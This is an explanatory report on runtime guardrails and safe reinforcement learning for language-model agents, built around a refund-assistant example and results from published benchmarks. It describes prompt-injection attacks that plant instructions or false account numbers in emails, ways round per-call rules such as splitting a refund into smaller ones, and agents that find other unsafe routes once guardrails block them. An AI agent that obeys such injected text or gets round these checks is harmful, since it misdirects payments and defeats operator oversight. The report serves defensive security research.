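# Guardrails and safe reinforcement learning in LLM agent loops: what they constrain and how reliable they are

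## What is an agent loop, and where can it be constrained?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, call other software. The model might search a database, edit a file or move money. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next, and engineers call this repeated cycle of reading, choosing and acting the agent loop. Companies now run such agents in software engineering, customer service and healthcare, where some actions are irreversible. Researchers and companies have built two kinds of safeguards that act on the loop. Runtime guardrails check actions from outside the model and can stop them. Safe reinforcement learning trains the model itself, or a second model that oversees it, by rewarding useful work and penalising breaches of a constraint.

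### One turn of the loop

A language model alone produces text and stops. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it becomes an agent only when surrounding software, called the harness, supplies at least tools to act with and a memory that lasts between calls. The loop the harness runs goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method that interleaved a model's written reasoning with actions.

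For example, an online shop might have an assistant that reads customer email and issues refunds. Its tools are `read_email`, `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_reply`. The shop's rules require a person to approve refunds above $50, cap every refund at the price of the order, and allow refunds only to the card that paid. A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. The steps below follow the description of OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), and they apply unchanged to refunds.

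1. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the rule set, a description of each tool and the request to deal with the new message.
2. The model receives the prompt as tokens (numbered fragments of text) and generates a reply one token at a time. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a named function with arguments. Here it is a call to `read_email`.
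3. The harness runs the function and appends the result, the customer's email, to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and requests `look_up_order`, which returns the price and the card. On the next pass it requests `issue_refund` for $38. The harness passes this to the payment system, and the money moves.
5. Once the payment system confirms, the model requests `send_reply` to tell the customer. It then writes a closing message that contains no tool call, which ends the turn.

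In the notation of *SafeHarness* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, the harness gives the model M a context cₖ at step k and receives a response rₖ = M(cₖ). If rₖ contains a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the next context, cₖ₊₁. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

The model therefore never calls the payment system directly. It writes a request that the harness carries out, so other software can always intervene before the request takes effect. The customer's email remains part of the input from which the model generates the refund call, so a stranger's words help determine what the shop pays out. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, more than most people would want to approve one by one.

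### Where a constraint can act

Developers can first constrain an agent in training, before the loop starts. They can adjust the model until it tends to refuse improper refunds, and it keeps that tendency in every harness. Training doesn't prevent every mistake, so *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts agents' tool calls, presents outside checking as a complement to training.

The next place to constrain the loop is the model's input. A developer can write rules into the prompt, as Codex does with a message about file permissions and when to ask the user for approval, but the model may fail to follow them. Developers can also filter the input. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes guardrails that screen user messages, retrieved data and stored memory before they reach the model. These guardrails mainly target prompt injection, which is text in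 the material an agent reads that tries to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a customer email might include a sentence asking the assistant to refund an order the sender never placed. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes models' vulnerability to these attacks to the fact that they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart.

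A constraint can also act while the model picks its next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software that samples from those probabilities can set some of them to zero. The shop could use this to prevent the model from writing an `issue_refund` call without an order number. The technique is good at enforcing the format of a call, but a correctly formatted call can still refund the wrong order.

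Most guardrails for agents act on the proposed tool call, when the action is fully specified by its name and arguments but has not yet run. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, models a guardrail at this point as a gate that can allow the call, block it, or substitute another. The gate needs the arguments as well as the tool's name, a point that *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) makes about permissions in general. For example, a $38 refund and a $3,800 refund use the same function, so the tool's name alone cannot distinguish them.

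Once the call runs, a sandbox can still limit it. A sandbox is an isolated execution environment that restricts which files, processes and networks an agent can reach. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) distinguishes the guard, which examines the meaning of a proposed call before dispatch, from the sandbox, which acts when running code tries to reach a resource. A sandbox could confine the refund tool to the payment provider's address, but it could not tell a justified refund from an unjustified one, since both open the same connection. The sandbox described in Codex's prompt also leaves gaps, because it applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. *guardscope* (2026) addresses the wider problem of measuring which actions runtime controls check at all.

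The last place to constrain the loop is the tool result. The harness can screen or strip what a tool returns before adding it to the context. For the shop, the main concern is the result from `read_email`. Since a result at one step is input at the next, the same filter can often screen both inputs and tool results.

Designers disagree about whether every tool call needs a check. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its guardrail just before the agent's final reply, on the grounds that inspecting every call would add substantial overhead. A check at that point can stop a reply that would leak private data, but it is too late to stop the shop's refund, which has already gone out.

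### What it means to trust an action

Trusting an agent here means letting an action run without a person checking it first. The operator can decide this for each action. For example, the shop might let its assistant issue a $38 refund but send a $300 one to a clerk. *Code as Agent Harness* proposes similar permission tiers. In high-risk cases, such as when an agent requests credentials or deploys a service, the harness stops the agent from acting on its own until a person decides. The case for removing the clerk depends on how well the remaining safeguards work, and they differ in strength.

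Some constraints prevent an action outright. Suppose the harness refuses every `issue_refund` call above $50 that lacks a record of approval. Then an unapproved $300 refund cannot go through that function, however an email is worded and whatever mistake the model makes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails and uses almost the same rule as its example of a commercial constraint. Because the rule checks each call separately, the assistant could still pay $300 as six refunds of $50. To prevent that, the shop would need something like the running daily total per recipient that Ray includes in his example of an email-and-payments assistant.

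Other safeguards, such as training, instructions in the prompt and second models that judge the agent's behaviour, make an action less likely. The gains can be large. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in simulated customer-service tasks, the share of runs that violated a requirement fell from 52% to 20%. Models have improved since GPT-5, so the figure may now be lower. Hong and colleagues argue that such progress is not enough when one irreversible transaction can do severe damage, because a business then needs assurance that certain actions are ruled out. This seems right for the $50 limit, which a line of code can enforce. The argument is weaker for a rule such as "refund only genuine damage", because nobody can write that check in code, and the person or model that has to judge instead can be wrong.

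Detection happens after the agent has acted. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) presents HarnessAudit, which examines trajectories for unauthorised tools, access to protected records and improper disclosure of information. A nightly audit like this could find the six $50 refunds, but that would help only if the shop could get the money back.

Mechanisms at the same point in the loop can differ in strength. For example, a code comparison and a judging model can both check a call to `issue_refund` before it runs, but only the comparison can guarantee that certain calls are blocked.

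### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and score. The program meets a situation, does something, receives a number that says how well things went, and changes so as to collect higher numbers in future. The situation is the state, the thing done is the action and the number is the reward. The policy is the mapping from situations to actions that training adjusts. For a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, because its parameters fix how probable each action is in a given context. (Papers on guardrails often use "policy" for a company's written rules as well; "rule set" avoids the confusion.)

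*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes customer service in these terms. The state consists of the databases and the full conversation history. An action is either a tool call or a message, and a transition function specifies how each action changes the state. The agent receives only observations, such as the record a lookup returns, rather than the whole state. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state reached. In the shop, `issue_refund` changes the payment record, the confirmation is the observation, and the reward might be 1 if the complaint is resolved.

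Training then searches for the policy with the highest average reward. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) writes this goal as maximising E[R(τ)], where τ is a trajectory that the model produces, R(τ) is its reward and E denotes the average over many such trajectories. The learned policy therefore depends on what R counts. If R counts only resolved complaints, an assistant can earn the full reward by refunding $400 for a $38 kettle. A single score at the end also leaves out the order of events. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a run which follows an injected instruction and aborts late can look much like one that refused at once. Safe reinforcement learning therefore accounts for the breach itself during training, often as a separate cost. In the standard formal model, the constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to maximise expected reward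 while keeping expected cost under a set limit.

### How to count errors

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of unsafe actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. In Ray's formal version, a judge gives each proposed action a score s, and the guardrail blocks the action when s reaches a threshold θ. Raising θ can lower the false-block rate but never raise it, and can raise the miss rate but never lower it. A guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

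When violations are rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are improper, and the guardrail has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%. It stops 18 improper refunds and lets 2 through, but it also stops 49 of the 980 proper ones, so nearly three in four of the refunds it blocks are proper. False blocks also become more likely over long runs. With a false-block rate of only 2% per call and independent errors, a run of 30 acceptable calls has a 45% chance of at least one needless interruption.

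Studies of prompt injection usually report the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. This rate measures the guardrail and model together, so it does not show the guardrail's miss rate. An attack can fail because the guardrail caught it, because the model ignored it, or because the model was too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because less capable models could not always complete the attacker's task.

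Task success is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run in the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the user everything essential. Debenedetti and colleagues measure task success both with and without attacks, because a defence is of little use if it stops the agent from completing its tasks.

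An agent can have acceptable scores for safety and for usefulness even if few of its runs are both safe and useful. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) therefore favour the safe success rate, which counts only tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a breach anywhere in the trajectory. They cite an experiment in which guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They caution that this is a single study that needs replication, but it is still a good reason to ask for the safe success rate.

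### The test suites

Most measurements of these mechanisms come from a handful of public test suites, two of which have confusingly similar names.

- AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests resistance to prompt injection with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases set in office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking.
- AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), measures whether agents refuse or carry out 110 openly malicious multi-step tasks (440 with variants), each with a harmless twin.
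- Agent Security Bench, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), covers ten scenarios and over 400 tools, with attacks aimed at different stages of the loop, from the prompt to tool use and memory.
- Agent-SafetyBench, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), runs agents through 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments to see whether they cause any of eight kinds of harm, many of them without an attacker.
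- τ²-bench, by Barres and colleagues, simulates customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company, and checks whether the agent solves the user's problem under a written rule set.

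## How do rule-based guardrails check a tool call?

A rule-based, or symbolic, guardrail compares each tool call with written rules before the call runs. The check doesn't use a language model and is deterministic, meaning that the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result. Hong and colleagues point out that access control and input checks have long protected conventional software in this way.

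### From request to verdict

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out the procedure in detail. The paper presents the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for authorising tool calls, and its author founded the company that develops the reference implementation. Each agent has a passport, a signed file that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. When the model requests a tool call, the harness holds it back while the checking software works through these steps:

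1. It looks up the agent's passport and denies the call if the passport is not active.
2. It denies the call if the passport does not list that kind of action, such as making payments.
3. It looks up the rules for that kind of action and denies the call if there are none.
4. It denies the call if the identity checks behind the passport fall short of the level those rules demand.
5. It compares the call's arguments with each rule. For a refund, it denies the call if the amount exceeds the limit, the currency is unsupported or the reason is not on the approved list.
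6. If the passport requires human approval, it escalates the call to a person.
7. Otherwise it allows the call. Every verdict goes into a signed log.

Escalation to a human happens after the rule check, so nobody can approve a call that breaks a rule. The reference implementation does not yet include escalation, so developers who want human approval have to build it themselves. If the checking service is unavailable, OAP denies the call (it "fails closed"), though operators can switch this off during development.

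Checking a tool call adds little delay. Over 1,000 requests, Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision on the company's servers, excluding the network trip. Evaluating the rules took only about 15 milliseconds of this, and fetching the passport and signing the verdict took most of the rest. Running the check locally took longer, 174 milliseconds, because each check had to start a separate Python process. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a median of 12.4 milliseconds for its prototype, which checks changes to cloud infrastructure. Tool calls typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds, so speed is not a serious objection to checking every one.

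OAP's rules compare a call's arguments with fixed limits and check each call separately. Many business rules require more information. To check whether a refund is going to the right card, the guardrail has to look up which card the customer paid with. To check whether the customer has logged in, it needs a record of what happened earlier in the conversation.

### A refund rule at work

Suppose the shop with the refund assistant replaces its rules with a single one: a refund needs prior authentication, goes only to the account that paid for the order, and stays under $500. In a simplified notation, the rule might look like this:

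```
permit   issue_refund(order, account, amount)
require  authenticate_customer succeeded earlier in this
         conversation, for the customer who owns this order
require  account == the account that paid for this order
require  amount < 500
deny     everything else
```

The assistant then proposes three refunds.

| Proposed refund | Authenticated? | Account that paid? | Under $500? | Verdict |
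|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38 to the original card, after the customer has logged in | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| $38 to a different card, after the customer has logged in | yes | no | yes | deny |
| $450 to the original card, before anyone has logged in | no | yes | yes | deny |

The guardrail reads the amount from the call, the original card from the shop's order database, and the login from its own log. It does not rely on claims from the model or the customer's email, which could be false. In *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a later benchmark set in a simulated bank, some attackers falsely claimed that a recipient was already verified, and seven of the fourteen models then sent money to recipients that the rules did not permit. None of these attempts worked when a guardrail compared the actual recipient with the approved list.

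The rule would still allow the same refund twice, since none of its conditions refers to earlier refunds.

### Four ways to write the rules

Researchers have built several languages for writing these rules. The languages differ mainly in what a rule can refer to and what happens when an agent breaks it.

Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a financial transaction. The condition tests something about that event, such as whether the amount exceeds a threshold. The enforcement part specifies what happens if the condition holds, such as asking the user for confirmation or making the agent re-examine its work. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote rules for agents that run code, for robots and for self-driving cars. The $500 limit fits this format easily. The rule about the original card may not, because such monitoring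 systems cannot express conditions on the data that tools read and change, according to *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues, uses rules to constrain tool calls according to the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, the shop could let its assistant call `issue_refund` with amounts below $500 and withhold every other payment tool.

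Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C for rules about the sequence of tool calls. A developer can specify that one call must come before or after another, with conditions on the arguments, the results and the system's state. In one example, similar to the shop's authentication rule, the agent can fetch an order's details only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order exists and belongs to that customer.

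Agent-C also differs in when it checks. It examines the call while the model is still generating it:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments.
2. Agent-C fetches whatever system data the rules mention.
3. It combines the rules, the history and the proposed call into one logical formula, and passes the formula to a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true.
4. If the formula cannot be true, Agent-C discards the call, moves the model back to an earlier point in its output and has it generate something else.
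5. After a set number of failures it gives up and puts an error message into the model's context.

Moving the model back requires access to its token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose. With their models, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again, which uses more tokens. Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce than rules about what must happen first. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and the model stops without doing so, there is no call to block, so Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

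LeanGuard, by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), uses Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Its rules come in three kinds. A permit makes a type of action possible, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a forbid rules an action out. With permits p, requirements r and forbids f that apply to a call, LeanGuard's decision is

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no evaluation error.

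LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and the guardrail has all the data it needs. It therefore denies by default any call that no permit covers. If the order database did not return the original card, a carelessly written rule such as "deny if the cards differ" might allow the refund, because the software never established a difference. LeanGuard denies the call because the data is missing.

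LeanGuard has three operators for conditions on the past. `Previous` requires that something was true at the last relevant event, `once` requires that it happened at some earlier time, and `since` requires that a condition has held continuously from some earlier event. The shop's authentication rule needs only `once`. LeanGuard also records an approved call before the tool runs, so an agent that retries after a timeout cannot use a single-use permission twice.

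Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's verdict matches the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history. The proof does not show that the rules are the right ones, and it applies only to calls that pass through LeanGuard.

### What the tests found

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task three times: without a guardrail, with a guardrail that reported only that a blocked call had not run, and with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

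| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 | 48 |

The zeros follow from LeanGuard's design, which runs only the calls its rules allow. The 33 is a minimum because the researchers could not determine afterwards whether a customer had consented. The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, so serious breaches were uncommon even without a guardrail.

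Task success, the more informative result, fell by 3.8 percentage points with a bare denial, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). With explanations, it fell by 1.8 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect with explanations varied by domain: success in retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while airline and telecom tasks improved slightly. In a repeat with one model on the official test tasks, retail success also fell, by 11.9 points.

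Explaining denials raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%. The direct gain in task success over a bare denial was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In many cases there was nothing to recover, because the action was already complete or the rules never allowed it.

Sankar and colleagues also tried using Lean to correct denied calls. Of 1,613 denials, 252 came from wrong argument values. For 88 of those, Lean found a similar call and proved that the rules allowed it, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search on recorded denials after the tests, so its effect on a live agent is unknown.

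Kamath and colleagues report more favourable results for Agent-C on retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. Useful task completion also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Part of that gain may come from the measure, which, like the safe success rate, gives an unguarded agent no credit for solving a task if it breaks a rule. Sankar and colleagues measure completion and compliance separately.

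In the same experiments, average compliance across open-weight models was 38% without a guardrail, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. DynaGuard, which has a second language model judge the agent, reached 74%. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, useful completion was 26% without a guardrail, 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C. AgentSpec therefore helped considerably, even though the developers of a competing system ran the comparison.

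Progent did worse in a similar comparison by Sankar and colleagues. Forbidden calls took effect in 36 of 1,390 runs with Progent, against 28 without any guardrail, and task success fell to 66.9%. The increase in forbidden calls could be due to chance. Constraints on tool names and arguments alone would not catch most of these calls, because they broke rules about earlier steps or the state of the system, such as identifying the customer before changing a phone line. The comparison also favours LeanGuard, because it counts breaches of LeanGuard's own rules. It did not measure how well Progent resists attackers, so it is weak evidence about that.

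The largest test under attack is Uchibeke's payment benchmark, which replays 4,371 attacks that people wrote during a public contest with prize money. It tests fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Under rules that allowed payments to only some recipients, the models alone made forbidden transfers in 140 of 76,842 runs. With OAP's check, they made none in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a successful payment. This is much better evidence than the headline result of the earlier OAP paper, in which all 879 attempts on the hardest level failed. That level's rules allowed no payments, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have done equally well.

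The payment benchmark has weaknesses too. One of the 790 contest sessions behind these figures accounts for 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers, so the rate for models alone depends heavily on a few attackers. The test included no legitimate customers, so it cannot provide a false-block rate. A payment to an approved recipient may still be fraudulent, because the check verifies who received the money but not whether it was owed.

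### How many requirements can become rules

Hong and colleagues went through the written requirements of three test suites sentence by sentence and asked whether code could enforce each one. It could for 93 of 126, or 74%. The share varied by field:

- 42 of 51 requirements for customer service in τ²-bench
- 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant in CAR-bench
- 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant in MedAgentBench

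Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. Most often the code only had to compare a call's arguments with a database, for example to confirm that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Only five requirements needed a more complex method that tracks the order of calls or the source of data. Such methods still matter because a few rules about order can account for many of the breaches. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, 17 of the 33 forbidden calls that ran had broken a rule about earlier events.

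The remaining 26% fell into four groups:

- Requirements about tone and manner, such as that a medical assistant should remain neutral.
- Bans on made-up information, since code cannot readily determine whether a sentence has support in the sources.
- Prescribed procedures, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip. These concern the conversation rather than any one tool call.
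- Requirements that depend on common sense, such as "do not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", where somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

Developers can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code could guarantee that this rule is followed, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

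The 74% comes from the three test suites that Hong and colleagues analysed, all for agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, so it is not a share of all safety requirements. A general-purpose assistant that can browse the web and run any program has no comparable list of rules. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 test suites for agent safety and found that 61% state no requirements and another 24% state only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". The medical requirements came from a language model rather than a hospital. The estimate still seems about right for a refund assistant, because a shop's rules are mostly about amounts, owners and dates.

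Hong and colleagues also measured how enforcement affects usefulness, and their results are more encouraging than LeanGuard's. With GPT-5, task success rose from 59% to 72% on in-car tasks and from 59% to 67% on medical records tasks, both statistically significant increases. On airline tasks it rose only from 68% to 70%. They attribute the gains to error messages, which stop the agent from finishing with a wrong result and prompt it to try something else.

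### Who writes the rules, and what happens when they are wrong

People write most rules by hand, though language models increasingly produce the first draft. For LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues had a model translate the written instructions of τ²-bench into Lean, then reviewed and corrected the result. The finished rule sets contain 45 rules in 583 lines and cover 43 tools, a manageable amount of work. Finding out what the rules should be can take longer than writing them. Hong and colleagues left ten enforceable medical requirements unimplemented because they had no expert to list details such as the correct dosage units for each drug.

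Both the review and the mathematical check can miss a mistake in translating a policy into a rule. In one of Agent-C's published examples, a retailer allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' rule accepts any payment method that matches the original or has "gift_card" in its name. They describe the rule as a faithful translation, but it never checks whose gift card it is. Unless the payment system checks this separately, Agent-C would approve a refund to a stranger's gift card, and its solver would confirm that the refund complied with the rule. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that LeanGuard's proofs have the same limit.

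Errors can also make a rule too strict. The shop's rule allows refunds "under $500", so it blocks a refund of exactly $500 even if the manager meant "up to $500". Two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the instructions in τ²-bench, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls.

When no rule covers an action, a guardrail that allows by default will miss it if it is unsafe, and one that denies by default will block it even if it is legitimate. Denying by default blocked legitimate work when Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of simulated applications for studying attacks on agents. They let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. Completion stayed at 75% in telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required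 changes, but fell sharply elsewhere. About half of the lost tasks were medical cases in which LeanGuard refused to let the agent register the patient.

Denying by default is still the better choice for refunds. Customers will complain if the shop forgets to permit something, and someone will fix the rule, but the shop may not learn that it forgot to forbid something until after the money has gone.

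## How can a guardrail limit where untrusted data goes?

Information-flow control checks where an argument's value came from, whereas the rules in the previous section mostly check the value itself, such as whether an amount is below $500. Each piece of data carries a label for its source and its permitted readers, and anything derived from the data inherits the label. The guardrail refuses a consequential tool call, such as a payment, if its arguments carry a forbidden label. Computer scientists developed the idea for conventional software in the 1970s, and several groups have adapted it to protect agents from prompt injection.

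The shop would need this for refunds that cannot go back to the original card. Suppose a customer has closed the card she paid with, and a clerk tells the assistant, "Refund the $38 for order 4417 to the account in the customer's latest email." The shop has no record to check the account number against, and a thief's number would look just as valid. The guardrail can still trace the number to an email, which a stranger could have written.

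### How labels combine

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data a label with two parts. One part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only readers on both lists may see it. For example, if the shop and the courier may read a delivery record, and the shop and the bank may read a payment record, only the shop may read a message based on both.

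The guardrail then enforces two rules:

- A consequential call runs only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. Developers can relax this for some arguments, for example by letting an agent send untrusted text to a trusted recipient.
- A call that sends data runs only if every recipient is a permitted reader. This rule doesn't stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can leak.

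Labels are harder to track through a language model than through conventional software, where a developer can trace which inputs affect which outputs. A model generates each token from its whole context, so a cautious guardrail has to treat everything the model writes after reading an untrusted email as untrusted. Costa and colleagues tested this approach in an ordinary agent loop with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Even without attacks, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

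### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls, an idea that the programmer Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
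2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls and labels each result with its sources and permitted readers.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that cannot call tools. The second model returns a value in a fixed format, and the interpreter stores it in a labelled variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the rule for that tool, a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

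For the clerk's request, the plan might look like this:

```
email   = read_email(order=4417)
account = ask_reader("Which account should get the refund?", email)
issue_refund(order=4417, account=account, amount=38)
```

An injected sentence such as "also refund order 9920" cannot add a call, because the planning model finished the plan before the system opened the email. Injected text could still trick the second model into returning a thief's account number, so separating the models is not enough. The interpreter refuses that refund because the value of `account` is labeled as coming from an email, and the shop's rule accepts only trusted accounts.

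| Account for the $38 refund | Source of the number | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's new account | typed by the clerk | trusted | allow |
| The customer's new account | email | untrusted | deny |
| A thief's account | email | untrusted | deny |

The second row is a legitimate refund that does not go through. The interpreter cannot distinguish it from the theft in the third row because both numbers came from the same place. The clerk could still make the refund by reading the email and typing the number into a new request, but a convincing fake email could fool the clerk too.

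Because it plans first, the model also has to write code for tool results it has never seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that developers had to add the exact result format to every tool's description before agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

In return, software can check the entire plan before the first tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that does this and asks the planning model to repair any plan that breaks a rule. For example, it can reject a plan that opens an incident ticket and never resolves it. A guardrail that checks one call at a time can't block this breach, because the problem is a missing call. In one test, the extension caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately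 chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

### FIDES, RTBAS and APPA keep the ordinary loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, or have a second model that has no tools answer a question about it.

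FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can hold. A yes or no has far less room for an injected instruction than free text, so a developer can let the planning model see and act on it. The shop's assistant could check whether an email reports damage and, if so, refund the original card. A malicious email could produce a false "yes", but it could not redirect the refund to another account.

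*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the labelled text in the context and hides parts of it at each step. A screener first picks out the passages the next action is likely to depend on. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that estimates how strongly each passage influences the output. The action takes the combined label of those passages, and RTBAS masks any passage whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. If the screener overlooks an untrusted passage, the model usually cannot read it, so the mistake may spoil the task but does not let the passage influence an action unnoticed.

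When an action would break a rule, RTBAS prompts the user to confirm it. This could save the customer's refund if the clerk checks the account number and doesn't approve requests out of habit.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, focus on what an agent can do after a refusal. They prove that once a context is too untrusted for a call, reading more data can never fix it. Their system, APPA, therefore reports possible remedies along with the refusal:

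- The agent can complete a missing earlier step, if that is what the rule requires.
- A person or an approved program can authorise the exact call. The approval covers no other call.
- Approved software can transform the data, for example by removing private details.
- The agent can read untrusted data in a temporary branch, a copy of itself that returns only values in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list. APPA discards everything else the branch has read.

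A branch could return a correctly formatted account number from the customer's email, but the format does not show whose account it is. Kravchenko and colleagues leave developers to decide whether to trust such values. For a refund, it is safer to have a manager approve sending $38 to that specific account.

### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

Published completion rates for CaMeL on AgentDojo vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites 77%. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks, or 51%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports 29 of 97, or 30%, for an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. Differences between models and test set-ups, such as whether the testers supplied the format of each tool's results, could explain much of the variation.

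The security results are more consistent. None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw* succeeded against CaMeL. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks in AgentDojo and a related test suite. However, CaMeL was slow, taking 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 seconds for the rule-based Progent.

Costa and colleagues report FIDES results for each part of AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks, and the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

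| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables, and a better model makes fewer. With the checks switched off, FIDES trailed an ordinary agent by 23.7 percentage points with GPT-4o but by only 6.3 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model.

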